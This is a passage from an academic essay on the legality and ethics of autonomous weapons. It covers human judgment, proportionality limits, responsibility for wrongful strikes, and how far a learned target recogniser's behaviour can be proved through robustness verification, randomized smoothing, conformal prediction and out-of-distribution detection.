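Asaro's main example is a civilian who may be taking a direct part in hostilities. ICRC guidance sets three conditions: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one party to the conflict against another. A man digging beside a road at night probably meets all three if he is burying a bomb for the enemy. He meets none if he is mending a water pipe, and he fails the third if he is burying the bomb to kill a rival in a family feud. Even a flawless recogniser might identify the same objects in all three cases, namely a man, a spade and a metal cylinder.

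In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, who were both teaching law at the US Naval War College at the time, place the human judgment earlier. They argue that a fully autonomous system is never entirely free of people, because someone has to program its parameters and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. Those people remain fully responsible for complying with the law. Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, goes further in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014). He thinks targeting decisions involve no subjective value judgments that a machine couldn't make, although he doesn't claim that any existing machine can perceive the facts it would need.

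Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, draws on both sides in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He agrees that the law does not allow weapons to make legal determinations. But he thinks a strike satisfies the standard of human judgment if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

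The wording of Article 57 seems to fit this view better than Asaro's. People may "plan" an attack days ahead, and the article requires them to refrain from deciding to *launch* certain attacks, so at least part of the assessment comes before launch. Even the ICRC places the main assessment at activation. Asaro asks for more than this, an informed human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force.

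State practice also counts against reading that demand into existing law. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that radar-guided guns that detect and engage airborne threats have been in service since the early 1980s, and more than twenty other states have adopted the American Phalanx system. If the law required a person to approve each target, their navies would have broken it whenever they let the gun fire automatically. But Sari adds that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against military objectives by nature, in settings where civilians are mostly absent. The practice therefore supports advance judgment only in similar settings. Asaro acknowledges such precursors, and he wants a treaty to spell out the principle he finds implicit in the law.

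He also compares targeting with a trial. Defendants have a right to question a rule and whether it fits their case, so he would reject an automated judge. He says there is "no measure of performance that such a system could reach" that would make it an acceptable replacement. This argument is persuasive for courts, but soldiers don't hear the other side before they fire, so a machine that replaces them can't take away a right to a hearing.

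A later clause of Article 57 supports Asaro's side better. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify to whom this must become apparent. If it must be apparent to the people in charge, a weapon that sends nothing back might never trigger the duty, and an armed force could avoid the duty by buying weapons without radios. If it is enough that the weapon's own sensors hold the data, the weapon has to be able to act on them. Neither reading clearly requires a person to watch throughout. CNAS pointed out in 2016 that many existing weapons, such as cruise missiles, have no real-time supervision. But a cruise missile usually flies to a target that somebody has chosen, while a weapon that searches an area for hours leaves more time for circumstances to change.

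Research can't change whom Article 57 addresses, but it can improve what those people know at launch and what a weapon can do with information that arrives after launch. For example, engineers could add a radio link or a rule that stops an attack when people appear near the target.

Asaro's conditions for a legitimate human decision are partly technical too. He thinks the person needs training, relevant information and time to deliberate. He writes that someone who confirms targets from a list streaming down a screen may be "no better than an automaton". Adding a person to the targeting process would not satisfy him unless the equipment allowed that person to deliberate.

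### Weighing civilian harm in advance

Perfect target recognition would not solve the problem of proportionality, because an attack on a correctly identified tank can still do excessive harm to civilians.

Armed forces already divide the assessment into two parts. Under the American method for estimating collateral damage, staff estimate how many civilians an attack would probably kill or injure, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings, and the likelihood that civilians are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that engineers could program a weapon to do something similar, because the method relies on objective data and algorithms. But the estimate only determines how senior an officer has to approve the attack. That officer must still decide whether the military advantage justifies the expected civilian deaths and injuries.

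The military advantage is harder to program because it depends on the course of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine an attack on a command post that would kill five civilians. The attack would bring a greater advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Similarly, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front.

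Schmitt and Thurnher's solution is for a person to set a limit beforehand on how much civilian harm would be acceptable for a type of target. The weapon attacks only if its estimate of the harm stays within that limit. They think a limit of one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Because a target's value changes, the limit must be either very conservative or adjustable. Operators could adjust it before launch or by radio while the weapon is searching. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that software will eventually adjust it as well, raising it for a concentration of tanks and changing it according to whether a tank is heading towards or away from the front.

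Human Rights Watch had already argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that nobody could program a robot to "duplicate the psychological processes in human judgment" that assessing proportionality requires (quoted in Schmitt and Thurnher). Sir Brian Burridge, a British air commander in Iraq, likewise expected a person using "rational judgement" to make the final check on proportionality (quoted in Asaro). The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) held that people must validate proportionality judgments because these are also moral judgments.

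Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law requires reasonableness and has never required perfection, from people or machines. This is a fair answer. A machine with a fixed limit also doesn't need to imitate human psychology, because a person has already done the weighing. The same is true if a person writes the rule for adjusting the limit, such as "accept two civilians if three or more tanks are together".

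If a model learns from past cases how much civilian harm to accept, nobody has chosen the value on which the weapon acts, and a lawyer reviewing the weapon could not determine that value from the model's parameters. The objection from Human Rights Watch is much more convincing against a weapon of that kind.

#### A limit that goes out of date

Suppose a commander launches a weapon at 14:00 to search a valley for tanks for an hour. Enemy tanks are shelling her infantry at a river crossing, and she sets the limit at one expected civilian death per tank. Assume that the weapon recognises tanks and counts civilians without error. At 14:20 the enemy gives up the crossing and its surviving tanks withdraw, out of ammunition. One of them stops beside a farmhouse with one person inside. The weapon identifies the tank, estimates one civilian death, which is within the limit, and fires.

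During the shelling, such a strike might have been proportionate. By 14:20, destroying the tank would gain little, and a commander who could see the whole situation would probably hold fire. A better recogniser would not have helped, because the weapon had identified everything about the farmhouse correctly but lacked a fact about the battle.

The commander may have acted lawfully if nobody could have foreseen the withdrawal. Schmitt and Thurnher note that an attack reasonably expected to kill five people, when five deaths would not be excessive, does not become unlawful because it unpredictably kills fifteen. But a fight for a crossing can easily end within an hour, and the ICRC would expect her to allow for that. If she hears of the withdrawal in time and can recall the weapon, Article 57 requires her to.

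Let *L(t)* be the greatest expected civilian harm that a reasonable commander would accept for one tank at time *t*. The law gives no formula for *L(t)*, but a commander can still form a view of it. To avoid the problem, a limit *m* fixed at launch for a mission of length *T* must satisfy *m ≤ L(t)* at every moment from 0 to *T*, so she must set *m* no higher than the lowest value that *L(t)* could foreseeably reach in that time. In the example, *L(t)* was at least one until the withdrawal and close to zero afterwards, so a limit of one was safe for a fifteen-minute mission but not for an hour-long one.

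So one solution is a shorter mission. Another is to set the limit on expected civilian harm at zero. There would then be no expected harm to weigh against military advantage, but the weapon would also leave intact many tanks that the commander could lawfully destroy.

A radio link would let her keep the higher limit until 14:20 and then lower it. Sassòli holds that such a system must constantly receive updated information on military advantage. But Schmitt and Thurnher give jamming as one of the reasons armed forces will want autonomous weapons, so the link may fail in the places where the weapon is most attractive. Engineers could reduce the danger by making the limit fall to zero whenever the weapon has received no message for, say, five minutes.

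Letting the weapon adjust its own limit looks less dependable. A tank driving away from the front may be fleeing or moving to a better firing position, and its direction alone isn't enough to tell which.

The commander would also need to set a limit on civilian deaths for the whole mission. If the weapon destroys twenty tanks and kills one civilian each time, someone who would accept the first strike might not accept twenty deaths.

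Researchers could therefore help with much of the proportionality problem, for instance by improving estimates of who is inside a building or by making radio links harder to jam. They can't determine how many civilian deaths destroying a tank would justify. They don't have to in open sea or empty desert, because with no civilians nearby the weapon behaves the same way whatever limit is set on those deaths.

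### Who answers for a wrong strike

Scholars call another worry the responsibility gap, and usually trace it to "Killer robots", a 2007 article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. As Asaro describes it, there may be no identifiable operator to hold responsible, or the system may behave so unpredictably that blaming the operator would be unfair. War crimes require a guilty mind, which a machine doesn't have. Commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates whom they failed to supervise, but that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so an atrocity might leave no one criminally liable.

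In theory the machine itself could bear the blame. Under the strongest definition of autonomy in *Robots and Respect*, an article on the ethics of these weapons, a system would be a moral agent with free will, responsible for its own actions. A function that turns sensor readings into scores does not meet that definition.

A flawless recogniser would close most of this gap. If a weapon always does what its users expect, any unlawful strike results from someone's choice about where to send it, what to let it attack, or how much harm to accept. The objection is mainly about unpredictability, so it weakens as weapons become more predictable.

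Real target-recognition systems make mistakes, and the usual reply is that commanders and states remain liable. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) discusses the frameworks for state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility, and the reply is not equally strong for both.

An individual's criminal liability depends largely on what counts as intent. A commander who orders 400 strikes with a weapon that errs once in 200 can expect about two wrong hits, without wanting them or knowing where they will happen. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that a person mean to cause a consequence or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that this commander knew, and the defence could answer that expecting a few errors is different from directing an attack at civilians. In the Orkan case,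 the judges inferred intent from the weapon's character and the leader's knowledge of its effects, but he had ordered far less accurate rockets fired at a city.

A state can be responsible for what its armed forces do even if nobody had a guilty mind, but it owes reparation only for violations of the law. If the commander acted reasonably and the law permitted the attack, there may be no violation, and the victims may have no claim. More accurate machines would make such cases rarer without changing the rule. States could change it by agreeing to compensate victims of mistaken strikes without proof of fault.

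Authors who favour or tolerate these weapons also see unresolved questions about accountability. Sassòli says that states must clarify the accountability of those who produce and program them. Under the CNAS principles, an armed force would have to investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants, and people would have to "take responsibility for the uncertainty" in a weapon's behaviour. It isn't obvious what taking responsibility would involve if nobody had committed a crime.

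Technical work can narrow the gap in accountability in practice. If a weapon stores the sensor data, scores and model version behind each strike, investigators can work out whether the model, the settings or the order was at fault. Careful testing may also expose commanders to more liability, because a commander who has read that a recogniser confuses water tankers with fuel trucks can't easily claim later that a mistaken strike on a water tanker was unforeseeable.

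### Dignity and the Martens Clause

Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a human life because they are not living beings, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Greater accuracy would not overcome this objection, because even a machine that made no recognition errors and applied every legal rule correctly would still lack understanding.

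Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). He was discussing law enforcement, where police may normally kill only as a last resort and so have to consider the person in front of them. The argument is harder to make in war, where soldiers may generally shoot enemy combatants who are still able to fight, without asking whether each poses an immediate threat. Heyns (2017) does discuss armed conflict, stressing that on-board computers would determine whom to use force against and when.

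Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports that critics have questioned the reliance on dignity, and older weapons do pose a problem for it. An artillery shell understands nothing, and its crew often can't see whom it will kill. If dignity requires only that some person takes the decision seriously, the commander who activates a learned weapon could meet the requirement. A defender of the argument might answer that a shell doesn't pick out individuals, whereas a learned weapon selects one man because his outline and movements match a pattern. This difference is real, but it is hard to explain why dying because of a pattern is worse than dying by chance. The answer also limits the objection mostly to weapons that target people, leaving it with little bearing on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

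Sassòli draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same contrast between people and machines. He has seen many violations by people in armed conflicts, and he writes that "only human beings can be inhuman". Robots cannot hate or fear and have no survival instinct. A soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects the victim's dignity, but was capable of respecting it and could have refused to fire. People who take dignity seriously may think this matters even when the soldier fires.

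*Crimes of Dispassion* adds that autonomous killing dehumanises the users as well as the targets, because authorisation and routine weaken moral restraint. This part of the argument is psychological, so researchers could test it, for example by studying whether people who work with such weapons come to approve attacks more readily.

IHL already addresses part of this concern by forbidding outrages upon the personal dignity of prisoners and others in an enemy's hands. But no treaty rule provides that a machine violates a combatant's dignity by selecting him as a target, so opponents often turn to the Martens Clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed the original version at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Where treaties do not cover a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

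The Martens Clause is law, since it appears in the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I, but lawyers disagree about what it does. On a narrow reading, it confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Others would use humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules, perhaps including Article 57. On the widest reading, public conscience alone can prohibit a weapon.

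The dignity objection would directly create a ban only under the widest reading, whose supporters would have to show what public conscience dictates. The call by 163 states for treaty negotiations in October 2026 is evidence of serious concern. It may also suggest that those states don't think a sufficient prohibition exists yet, although states sometimes write existing customary law into treaties.

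Some lawyers resist any sharp line between law and ethics. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell describes a view that legal principles derived from fundamental moral principles cannot be reinterpreted for the sake of a military lead. The ICRC keeps law and ethics further apart in its position paper, which sets aside dignity and the Martens Clause and asks states to address ethical concerns in addition to legal requirements. The ICRC's approach seems to describe current law better. The dignity objection is at present mainly ethical, though it can influence how lawyers read vague rules, and states could make it binding by treaty.

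The objection appeals to campaigners because technical progress can't refute it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article on the case for a ban, puts human dignity first. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that some duty-based arguments support particularly restrictive readings of "meaningful human control", so a campaigner who asks for control instead of a ban may still be asking for a person to judge every strike.

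### Should a weapon that outperforms soldiers be allowed?

Other scholars think the ban itself needs a moral defence. Asaro explains that the roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed translating IHL, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into programming constraints. An "ethical governor" would then block any action that the constraints prohibit. Arkin argues that robots could be sacrificed where nobody would expect a soldier to give up their life, and might therefore avoid many human mistakes and comply with IHL better than people do. Sassòli argues similarly that people often kill to avoid being killed, while a robot can wait until the last moment, when it is clear that the target is legitimate.

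If Arkin is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman favour developing the existing law to deal with these weapons. Asaro lists earlier work by Anderson and Waxman among the arguments that a prohibition is premature, unnecessary or even immoral.

Human performance leaves room for improvement. The CNAS principles cite an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. On these figures, even perfect identification would have prevented only about half of the casualties. Perfect object recognition would probably have prevented fewer, because some of the mistakes must have been about whether a person was a fighter, which can depend on intent.

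The main legal reply is that IHL imposes duties in each attack and has no rule permitting a weapon just because it outperforms the average soldier. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it should make these decisions. He also warns against basing the standard on how people act at their worst. Excusing a soldier who errs under extreme stress does not mean that the error met the standard.

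Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 4 of every 100 civilian vehicles they encounter, and a weapon wrongly attacks 2, both of them ambulances of a particular design. A commander who knows this and sends the weapon to an area with such ambulances can't defend an attack on one by citing the weapon's lower average error rate, because the law protects each ambulance regardless of how the weapon performs elsewhere.

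Comparisons still matter legally, because the duty of precautions can oblige a commander to use whichever feasible weapon would spare the most civilians. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, but a commander may also be able to give a soldier the same recogniser and let the soldier make the final decision. If a soldier with the recogniser wrongly attacks only 1 vehicle in 100, the autonomous weapon is the worse option, even though it makes fewer wrongful attacks than an unaided soldier.

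An autonomous weapon doesn't always have to outperform soldiers to be lawful. Some scholars whom Schmitt and Thurnher cite require only that its sensors and targeting programs be at least "comparable" to those of piloted aircraft. Armies may lawfully fire artillery shells where there are no civilians, even though a shell can't distinguish a civilian from a soldier.

A lower error rate per strike can also come with more harm overall. If soldiers carry out 1,000 strikes and 4 per cent are wrong, they hit 40 wrong targets. If a cheap weapon halves the error rate but allows 3,000 strikes, it hits 60. Asaro similarly worries that governments may start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. *Crimes of Dispassion* criticises the case for more humane machines as too abstract and idealised. That criticism is fair for any version of the case that compares error rates but ignores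 how people will use the weapons.

Sassòli says scholars and states still have to settle the parameters for comparing these weapons with people. A useful comparison would give the weapon and people the same scenes, information and time, report errors separately for each type of target, and also test people working with the machine's help. If the weapon alone did best on every type of target, and was not used so much more that total harm rose, the duty of precautions would be a strong argument for using it. People who object on grounds of dignity, or who share Asaro's view that the law requires a person to deliberate, would still have reason to reject its use.

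## What can be proved about a learned target recogniser

The ICRC argues, in part, that users cannot foresee what an opaque weapon will attack. That claim depends on how much engineers can prove about a recogniser's behaviour. Some limits on proof are intrinsic and could justify a permanent ban, because they would remain however much computing power and skill engineers had. Others are current limits that better methods may reduce, and these support a rule for states to revisit as methods improve.

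### Writing down correct behaviour

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of correct behaviour. For some learned systems this is easy to write. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before. These networks receive inputs such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. Under one rule, the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" must be no higher than 1,500 when the other aircraft is much slower and more than about 56,000 feet away. Every term in the rule is a number that the network receives or produces, so a computer can check it.

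A camera-based recogniser receives only pixel brightness values, and the rule "never attack a civilian vehicle" isn't written in terms of pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. An engineer can define a pedestrian as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head, but then has to define a leg. Defining a tank by its turret and tracks has the same problem. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that nobody can specify "correctly classify pedestrians" in a form that verification tools can analyse.

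Checking a recogniser against every possible image doesn't help. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few such grids make sense and nobody can describe which ones. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), verification over all pixel values always produced counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts rejected as too unlike anything a camera would record.

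Researchers have tried to replace the missing definition with something a computer can calculate. *CAMUS* uses a simulator whose settings determine where it draws a pedestrian, so engineers can try to prove that a driving system avoids every pedestrian the simulator can draw. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network, trained to recognise stop signs, and suggests that regulators might supply such reference networks. A government could perhaps supply one for ambulances, and engineers could then try to prove that a weapon never fires when the reference network detects an ambulance. But the proof would not cover an ambulance that the reference network missed.

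For physical objects such as tanks, further research could partly ease the specification problem. We may never be able to define a tank in pixels, but better simulators and reference networks would make proofs more useful. For legal status, the limit is intrinsic whenever the sensor data don't contain the deciding fact. If the man burying a bomb by the road produces the same data whether he is helping the enemy or pursuing a family feud, a recogniser with fixed parameters will give the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one. Another sensor would help only if it recorded a difference between them, and a motive may leave no trace at the scene.

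Engineers can write much better specifications for the ordinary code around the recogniser than for the recogniser itself. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a method for proving limits on what an AI system can do, whatever its model outputs. The method covers rules about the system's actions and state, but not properties such as truthfulness, which require someone to interpret the output. A similar method could prove that a weapon's software never releases a munition outside certain coordinates, after a deadline, or after the fourth strike.

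Proof works best on the operational limits the ICRC asks for, which cover area, duration and number of strikes, and worst on the target profile. Even a proof about coordinates would assume that the navigation system reports the right position. *Containment Verification* also states that its guarantee applies to a model of the software, not to the running program.

### Proving that a label stays the same

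Since nobody can specify "tank" in pixels, researchers mostly try to prove a weaker property called local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to an image *x* and every image *x′* within a distance *ε* of it. If they measure distance by the largest change to any pixel, *ε* = 8/255 means that each brightness value may change by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

Proving even this can take a very long time. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we fix which of the two each unit does, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers handle easily. But a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these behaviours, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for each of the collision-avoidance networks, with their 300 units.

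Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. They represent true as 1 and false as 0, and build a small network for each condition that calculates 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)), where *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the values of the three alternatives. The result is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The results for all *n* conditions add up to *n* only if the choice satisfies every condition.

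A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can. If they are right, no better program could remove this limit, but it applies only to the hardest cases. Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many units in practice, and proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks.

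Later tools are much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about those networks, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Some of the original attempts had taken days or never finished. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates how high and low each layer's values can go, and splits the problem into smaller cases when those bounds are too loose. In the main track it settled 3,164 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, though about a third of the questions concerned tiny networks that classify sentences. Size alone no longer rules out a proof, since the tool also settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

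The results for image recognition are still weak. The competition included networks trained to make proofs easier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 per cent would keep their correct label if no pixel changed by more than 2 levels. Another network, trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and 35.5 per cent could be proved to keep their correct label under changes of that size. The second network was therefore wrong on about 43 per cent of ordinary images, and no army would want a recogniser with that error rate, even if all its correct answers could be proved to withstand such changes.

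Another set of problems used traffic-sign recognisers that correctly labelled between 82 and 96 per cent of German test images. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found a label-changing alteration in 36 of them. A recogniser can therefore score well on test images and still change its label when someone alters an image slightly. A third set involved a moving camera. The best tools settled 99 of 100 cases, but only for movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A drone moves much farther than that between video frames.

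The verification tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one, although one unfinished tool accounted for 955 of the 1,135 failures. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs in all 200 cases involving small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof there because the set's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, and a legal reviewer would be wise to ask for the same.

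All these weaknesses are current limits, and several have shrunk quickly. A more lasting problem is that a proof of local robustness doesn't show that the label is right. If a recogniser labels a picture of a water tanker as a tank, the proof shows that it will give every slightly altered version of that picture the same label.

### How far a robustness certificate reaches

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes randomised smoothing, a technique that works without analysing the inside of the network. The engineer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and uses the most common label. A slightly altered image produces nearly the same mixture of noisy copies, so the most common label is likely to stay the same.

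Let *σ* be the strength of the noise, *p*A a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and *p*B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The label then provably stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Its value is about 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

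This method measures distance by squaring the change in each brightness value, on a scale of 0 to 1, adding the squares and taking the square root. Within a radius of 1.16, someone could change 100 values by about 30 levels each on a scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by about 9 levels each. A change spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels could be no more than about three-quarters of a level per value.

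A picture of an unfamiliar vehicle is far outside this range. If it differs from a training picture by 50 levels in every value, the two are about 76 apart, some 65 times the radius. The engineer can calculate a new certificate around the new picture, but it would only show that small changes don't alter the label, which could still be wrong. A camouflage net over a tank also puts its picture outside the range, because the net changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. The certificate is most useful against an enemy who can make tiny, carefully chosen changes to the image.

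Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. Stronger noise increases the radius for given probabilities but also hides the details that distinguish objects. In 2019, their classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, were provably correct on 37 per cent of images at a radius of 1 and on 12 per cent at a radius of 3.

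These accuracy figures are a current limit. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes how researchers have since improved results by using diffusion models to remove the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0 per cent accuracy at a radius of 1.25, but on handwritten digits, which are much easier to tell apart than vehicles in a landscape.

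### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction deals with correct labels more directly, by giving a set of labels that should include the right one instead of a single label. Suppose engineers have 999 labelled scenes that they didn't use for training. For each scene they calculate a strangeness value, equal to 1 minus the model's score for the correct label. They take the 990th smallest value as a cut-off. For a new scene, the system keeps every label whose strangeness is no higher than the cut-off. The result might be "tank", "tank or truck", or no label, and engineers could allow the weapon to fire only when "tank" is the sole label.

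The set has at least a 99 per cent chance of including the correct label. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) gives the general form of this guarantee. It holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will produce large, unhelpful sets. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the old and new scenes would be equally probable in any order. The new scene's strangeness value is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values, so it has at least a 99 per cent chance of being within the first 990.

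If the army records its 999 scenes in a desert and uses the weapon in a town, the new scenes may be systematically stranger and this reasoning fails. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, mild departures from exchangeability cause only mild losses of coverage. That could help if the weather changes a little between the recordings and the attack, but it helps less against an enemy who deliberately makes the scenes different. Any guarantee has to assume some connection between the old data and the new, because recordings from one place can't by themselves prove anything about an arbitrary other place. Whether an army can record enough scenes near the battlefield is a practical question.

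Even with exchangeable data, a 99 per cent guarantee may not protect civilians well. In the earlier example of an area with 20 tanks and 1,800 civilian trucks, the guarantee allows about 18 of the 1,820 vehicles, on average, to receive a set that omits their correct label. All 18 could be trucks labelled only "tank". The weapon might then destroy 18 trucks and at most 20 tanks, and the guarantee would still hold.

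Engineers could reduce this danger by calibrating on trucks alone and requiring a much lower error rate. To keep the expected number of mislabelled trucks to one, they would need an error rate of 1 in 1,800 and at least 1,799 recorded trucks. That is achievable, though the weapon would probably fail to fire at many more real tanks.

Conformal prediction can't guarantee that its prediction sets will be reliable for every kind of vehicle. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the sets may systematically miss the correct label in one subgroup and include it more often than necessary in another. It offers methods for guaranteeing coverage in some large groups chosen beforehand. But Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without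 assumptions about how the data arise. An ambulance of a design that nobody recorded may be in a group for which the system is nearly always wrong.

An average from matching conditions could still support a commander's forecast, but it would support it much less if the commander knew such ambulances were common in the area.

### Teaching a weapon to abstain

Engineers could also design a weapon not to fire at anything unfamiliar. They add a detector that calculates how closely a new input resembles the training data, and set a threshold below which the weapon does not fire. This spares unfamiliar civilian vehicles, but also some military ones.

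Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, then measure the percentage of unfamiliar images that also pass. *TSRE* (2025) gives the usual definition of this figure, called FPR95. A perfect detector would score 0 per cent, and one that guessed at random would score 95 per cent.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) measured how often 21 detectors, used with a large image classifier, let unfamiliar images through. On eleven existing collections of such images, the best detector let through between 1.2 and 48.2 per cent. On three collections whose makers had carefully removed familiar objects, the figures were 12.2, 16.9 and 18.8 per cent. On the paper's own new collection, drawn from ImageNet's validation images, the figure was 65.0 per cent. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing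 the results. An army would have to choose one before knowing what unfamiliar objects the weapon would meet.

If 200 unfamiliar civilian vehicles drove past, a detector with a rate of 16.9 per cent would let through about 34 of them, and one with a rate of 65 per cent would let through 130. The weapon would attack only those the recogniser then labelled as tanks, so the number of wrong strikes could be much lower. But these rates were measured on photographs of household objects and animals, so they are a poor guide to the rates for military sensors. The wide range of results mainly shows that a detector's score on one set of images is little help in predicting its score on another.

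The current rates may improve, but there is also a theoretical obstacle. A recogniser learns only from familiar examples, but it may meet any kind of unfamiliar object. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in some settings, no learning method can succeed against every possible kind of unfamiliar input. In one setting, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, success requires a model flexible enough to represent practically every way of labelling the inputs. Real models are more restricted, which is a large part of why they can learn from limited data.

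Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of training data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount needed may vary by case. Several negative results become positive under the second definition, and they provide algorithms for the cases where learning is possible.

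This argument makes it less likely that abstention is hopeless, but it only promises that some amount of data would be enough. A legal reviewer would still want to know whether the army had collected that much for this battlefield. The limit is intrinsic if unfamiliar objects can be anything at all, but less severe if an army can realistically narrow the possibilities, as it might for ships in a closed stretch of sea.

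Abstention also does nothing for familiar objects that have gained legal protection, such as a tank whose crew is surrendering.

### Opaque mechanisms and predictable behaviour

A weapon can be opaque or unpredictable without being both. For example, a hand-written program that attacks any vehicle with a hot engine is transparent, but a commander who doesn't know which engines are running in a town can't predict which vehicles it will strike.

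Researchers can sometimes prove how a network will behave without being able to explain how it works. Katz and colleagues wrote that the structure of large networks makes them incomprehensible to people, but they still proved how 45 collision-avoidance networks would behave. They could do this because they had a specification. The same approach is less help with a camera-based recogniser, for which nobody has an equally good specification.

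Explanations can still improve predictions. Interpretability researchers try to work out what calculations a network performs. By 2026 they could identify patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable features, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the output changed. Much of this work concerned language models, but similar methods might show that a target recogniser's score for "tank" depends heavily on sand-coloured ground. Engineers could then retrain the model, or the commander could avoid using it where civilian vehicles drive on sand.

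Finding one such shortcut doesn't show that there are no others, and researchers can't yet give a complete account of how a large network works. Part of this limit may be intrinsic, because a function with millions of parameters may have no accurate explanation short enough for a person to follow.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues more broadly that any sound verification system of a very general type will fail on some instances, regardless of computing power, because they contain more information than the system can describe. Even if this is correct, it doesn't show that any particular recogniser is unverifiable. A digital image has a finite number of possible values, so a computer could in principle settle any local robustness question about a fixed network by trying every image within the permitted distance. There are too many images to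 do this in practice, so the methods used in the competition matter more to a weapons reviewer than the general theorem.

#### Are soldiers any less opaque?

Supporters of learned weapons can reply that human minds are opaque too. A commander can't inspect a soldier's brain, and a soldier's sincere explanation for shooting may be wrong. The law has never required anyone to explain how a soldier's visual system recognised a tank. This is a good argument against a rule that would prohibit a weapon merely because nobody can explain its scores.

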